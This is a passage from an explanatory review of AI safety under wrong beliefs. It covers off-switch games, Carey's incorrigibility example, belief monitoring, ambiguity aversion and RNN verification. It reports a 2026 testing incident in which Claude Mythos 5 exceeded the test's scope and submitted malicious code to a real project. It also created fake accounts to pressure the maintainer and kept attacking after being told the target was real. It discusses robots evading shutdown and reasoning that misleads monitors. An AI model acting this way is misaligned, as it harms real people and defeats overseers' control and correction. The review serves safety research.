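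*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any belief and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) treats the person's preferences as messages to the robot, and also notes that a robot has less reason to defer if it is too certain and considers people irrational. All of this assumes that the robot can learn about U only from the person's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information might disable its switch, learn more, and then decide.

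### The objection from a wrong model

These results also assume that the robot's belief is correct. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects that an off switch is there for cases in which something has gone wrong, and the belief may be what went wrong. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the general framework for robots that learn what a person wants while helping them.)

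In Carey's example, a safe action is worth 1 to the person. A risky action is worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so it is worth either 2 or −50. Only the person knows θ. In 10% of cases, a programming error reverses a sign, so the robot calculates 2 + 52θ and values the risky action at 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so the robot takes the risky action whatever it believes about θ and whatever the person advises. In half of these cases, or 5% of all games, the result is −50. This lowers the average value per game by 2.5, which is more than the other cases can add.

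A shutdown button does not help if the robot can choose whether to obey it, because the robot calculates that shutting down only loses reward. The robot is uncertain about θ and updates correctly on what the person says, but it assigns no probability to the formula being wrong. According to Carey, a wrong prior can easily do the same damage. For example, a robot certain that U = +1 could only interpret an order to shut down as a mistake.

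Carey chose the 10% error rate and the loss of 50, so the example shows that deference can fail but not how often it would. Carey accepts that, as the theorems show, the robot has a reason to defer if the prior and the reward formula contain no errors.

Carey considers several replies to the objection:

- *A hard-coded override.* If the robot must obey a shutdown order, the person can order the safe action and then shut down any robot that disobeys. This is worth 0.9 on average. It fails if the robot can avoid situations in which the button works.
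- *A reward for shutting down.* A large enough reward makes the faulty robot shut down, but the working robot does so too, and nothing useful gets done.
- *Indifference.* The robot receives as much for shutting down as it would have expected from carrying on. Carey finds a simple version of this brittle, because even a tiny benefit from avoiding the button makes the robot avoid it.
- *A trial period.* The robot follows orders for a while and becomes autonomous only if its model predicts those orders well. But if the model confuses a good action with a bad one, it can predict the orders perfectly and still take the bad action later.

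Carey prefers a small, separate shutdown module, simple enough for engineers to verify, that the robot has no reason to remove or evade. Building one would still require getting the robot's incentives right, but not every part of its model. Carey thinks such systems are feasible but doesn't construct one.

Learning preferences by watching people has a related problem. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that if the learner has the wrong transition probabilities or discount factor, the reward it infers is not, in general, guaranteed to lead to the right policies. The paper adds that small errors presumably lead to similar policies. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) finds that some of the negative results disappear if the learner considers only certain kinds of reward. For instance, a learner may tolerate some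 errors about transitions if rewards depend only on the present state and action, but the designer must then be right that people's preferences have that form.

### Telling an agent that its target is real

An incident with a language-model agent shows how hard it can be to tell a wrong belief from a bad use of a right one. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, with live internet access and without the usual cyber safeguards. The model was supposed to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), it went beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the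 maintainer into accepting it. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

During the attack, the model referred to the maintainer as a simulated part of the exercise. A natural explanation is that it believed this and would have stopped if it had known the maintainer was real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this explanation by replaying the incident in a simulation. They edited the summary the model received of its earlier work, inserting as many as 16 clarifications that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test.

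With roughly four clarifications about the target, the model more often than not said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but its attack rate did not fall. With all 16 clarifications, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. Adding a section that told it not to attack reduced this to three of 25.

The researchers relied on the model's written reasoning and its answers to questions, which they list as a limitation, and did not measure its beliefs. At least three explanations fit this evidence. The model may have acted on a belief that the target was simulated, although it answered differently when asked. It may have represented the truth but not used it to choose actions, as language models sometimes do in simpler tasks. Or it may have used the truth but given the harm too little weight. For example, if success were worth 1 against a simulated target and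 −100 against a real one, an attack would be justified only if the probability of a real target were below about 1%. An agent that valued the harm at −1 would attack at any probability below 50%.

In any case, the model did not update as a good Bayesian would. As it continued with the task, it said more often that the maintainer was simulated. The maintainer was real, so evidence should on average have moved its answers the other way. Järviniemi and colleagues also catalogued 15 kinds of invalid argument in the answers of several models, all for the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. One was that a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant shows that the maintainer is an AI. The researchers call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training rewarded conclusions that let the model finish its task, but they say their evidence for this cause is indirect.

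Even if the model had updated perfectly, it might have attacked, because Bayes' rule doesn't determine an agent's goals. Better beliefs make an agent with a harmful goal more effective. An agent rewarded for letting the tiger out should listen just as carefully as one rewarded for avoiding it. With a lead of two growls and the correct sensor model, it will find the tiger 97% of the time.

### Training for ambiguity aversion

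If an agent's goals are acceptable, one remedy for wrong beliefs is to make it more cautious where it lacks knowledge. Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Bayes-optimality*, distinguish risk, where the agent knows the probabilities, from ambiguity, where it does not. A Bayes-optimal agent treats them alike. Offered a certain payoff of zero or a draw from a box of marbles with unknown payoffs, it applies a prior to the unknown payoffs, and if they average zero it has no preference. An ambiguity-averse agent takes the certain payoff. One way to describe such an agent is to give it several priors and let it value each action by the worst of them:

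value of a = minimum over the priors of the expected reward for a

Suppose a Tiger agent allows for a hearing accuracy of either 85% or 70% and judges each action by the worse case. After two matching growls, the worse-case expected reward for opening a door is −7.1, so the agent keeps listening. After three, it is +2.0, so the agent opens a door. Waiting for a lead of three growls instead of two lowers the long-run reward per step only from 1.08 to 0.98 if the accuracy is 85%, and raises it from −2.36 to −0.60 if the accuracy is 70%. Three growls are not enough if the accuracy is 65%, because opening a door then has an expected reward of −4.9.

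Grau-Moya and colleagues train this caution into LSTM agents without giving them a list of priors.

1. Train several agents separately on the same familiar tasks. They learn to agree on those tasks but tend to disagree on unfamiliar ones.
2. Freeze these agents and train another policy on top of them. It receives their value estimates and not the original observation.
3. Include some unfamiliar tasks in this second stage. If the agents' disagreement tends to precede low rewards, the top policy learns to be careful when they disagree, and if it precedes high rewards, the policy learns to be bold.

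In simple decision tasks, agents trained this way became sensitive to ambiguity. Because the top policy receives only the amount and pattern of disagreement, it can in principle apply the same caution to situations it wasn't trained on.

The method relies on disagreement between agents, which a changed sensor may not cause. A growl sounds the same whether it is 85% or 70% accurate, so ten agents trained at 85% would all still act on a belief of 0.970 after two growls. Their confident agreement would give the top policy no warning. The agents might begin to disagree only after long runs of conflicting growls, which were rare in training, and by then an agent would usually have opened a door. *Epistemic Artificial Intelligence is Essential for Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that POMDP research still lacks comprehensive methods for handling uncertainty about the observation probabilities.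 This agent would need such a method.

Later work uses disagreement in similar ways. In *When to Plan* (2026), a policy decides whether to react at once or stop and plan. It receives the disagreement among several networks instead of the raw state, so that unfamiliar states do not confuse the policy too. *RACER* (2024) trains a driving robot to be averse to this kind of uncertainty and reports fast driving with fewer crashes. This evidence is more practical than that from the decision tasks, although it covers crashes during learning, not a sensor that changes afterwards.

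Caution is not always the best response to missing knowledge. Designers of agents that learn from a fixed set of recordings often build in pessimism about anything the recordings don't cover. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) instead proposes a neutral Bayesian approach, in which the agent averages over the plausible environments and adapts as it finds out which one it is in. This suits an agent that can recover from early mistakes, but an agent that opens the tiger's door receives the full penalty before it has learned anything.

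### Monitoring decoded beliefs

Designers could also monitor an agent's decoded beliefs while it is in use, but decoding alone would not catch the Tiger agent's error. A decoder fitted during training converts a lead of two into a probability of 0.970, and it keeps doing so after the sensor gets worse. The monitor therefore has to compare the decoded probability with something outside the agent.

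The monitor could check outcomes. Over 50 door openings, an agent that is right 97% of the time should meet one or two tigers, and this one will meet about eight. But by then the agent has already met the tigers, so it is safer to check its expectations against the growls. In 100 separate pairs of growls, about 26 should disagree if each growl is 85% accurate, but about 42 will disagree at the actual accuracy of 70%. That difference is nearly four standard deviations, and the monitor can detect it without anyone opening a door.

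The household agents studied by Wang and colleagues offer some evidence that monitoring can work. The agents failed mainly by neglecting observations, and the researchers could find the wrong beliefs behind these failures by asking simple questions. But the researchers knew the true state, which a monitor in the field often will not, and they asked about facts they already knew were important.

Reading an agent's written reasoning is easier than decoding its activations, but the AISI case shows that the reasoning can mislead whoever reads it. Järviniemi and colleagues report that Anthropic's monitor would probably not have raised an alarm in one of Anthropic's own incidents with the same model, because the model's invalid reasoning made its actions look acceptable. A probe of the activations might have found that the model represented the target as real, but it might equally have found the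 same false belief. The probe would also have to pass the intervention tests described earlier before anyone relied on it.

### Verifying a recurrent policy

A third approach leaves beliefs aside and asks how often an agent's memory could lead it to a forbidden action. Marzari and Marchesini (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, do this with a method called RNN-ProVe. Testing every possible memory state is misleading, because the agent could never reach most of them, and they prove that an exact calculation over the reachable ones is intractable in general. Their method estimates the answer instead:

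1. During training, record which memory states occur in each environment state.
2. Train a classifier on these records to judge whether a memory state is feasible in a given environment state.
3. Choose an environment state to check, draw memory states at random, and keep those that the classifier accepts.
4. Feed each one to the policy along with the current observation, and count how many lead to the forbidden action.

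The margin of error combines the classifier's error rate with the sampling error. To keep the sampling error below ε with probability 1 − δ, the method needs at least ln(2/δ) / (2ε²) accepted memory states. For ε = 0.02 and δ = 0.0005, that is about 10,400 states.

The researchers tested GRU agents that had been trained with Hausknecht and Stone's method and had learned to cross grids with obstacles. The forbidden action was one that leads to a collision. The table gives the average share of memory states that led to the forbidden action.

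| Grid | Slower reference method | Random memory states, no classifier | RNN-ProVe | RNN-ProVe's margin at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 1.44% | 23.87% | 1.42% | ±1.0 points |
| 8 × 8 | 13.01% | 21.24% | 13.37% | ±1.05 points |
| 16 × 16 | no result in 45 minutes | 4.94% | 0.79% | ±2.61 points |

RNN-ProVe took a few hundredths of a second, while the reference method took nearly four minutes on the smallest grid and over 17 minutes on the next. Without the classifier, the estimates were far too high. The 8 × 8 agents had performed well in training, and their average return did not show a weakness near certain obstacles. On the largest grid, the margin is wider than the estimate, and the true share could be above 3%.

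Marzari and Marchesini mention several limits. The method works only with discrete states and actions, and it needs very many samples if violations are rare. It also depends on how much of the feasible memory the agent visited in training. A memory state that arises only in a changed environment would be missing from the records, and the classifier might reject it as impossible. The guarantee also assumes that the classifier is as accurate on randomly drawn memory states as it was on the held-out data.

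RNN-ProVe's percentages are not accident rates either, because the method counts every feasible memory state equally, however rarely the agent is in it. For example, the optimal Tiger counter has five feasible positions. If the tiger is on the left and opening the left-hand door is forbidden, only one position, a lead of two for the right, leads to the forbidden action. RNN-ProVe would therefore report 20% whether the agent's hearing is 85% or 70% accurate, since all five positions are possible in both cases. But the agent opens the tiger's door 3.0% of the time at 85% accuracy and 15.5% of the time at 70%. The method would find the dangerous memory state, but its percentage would not show that the worse sensor makes an episode about five times as likely to end there.
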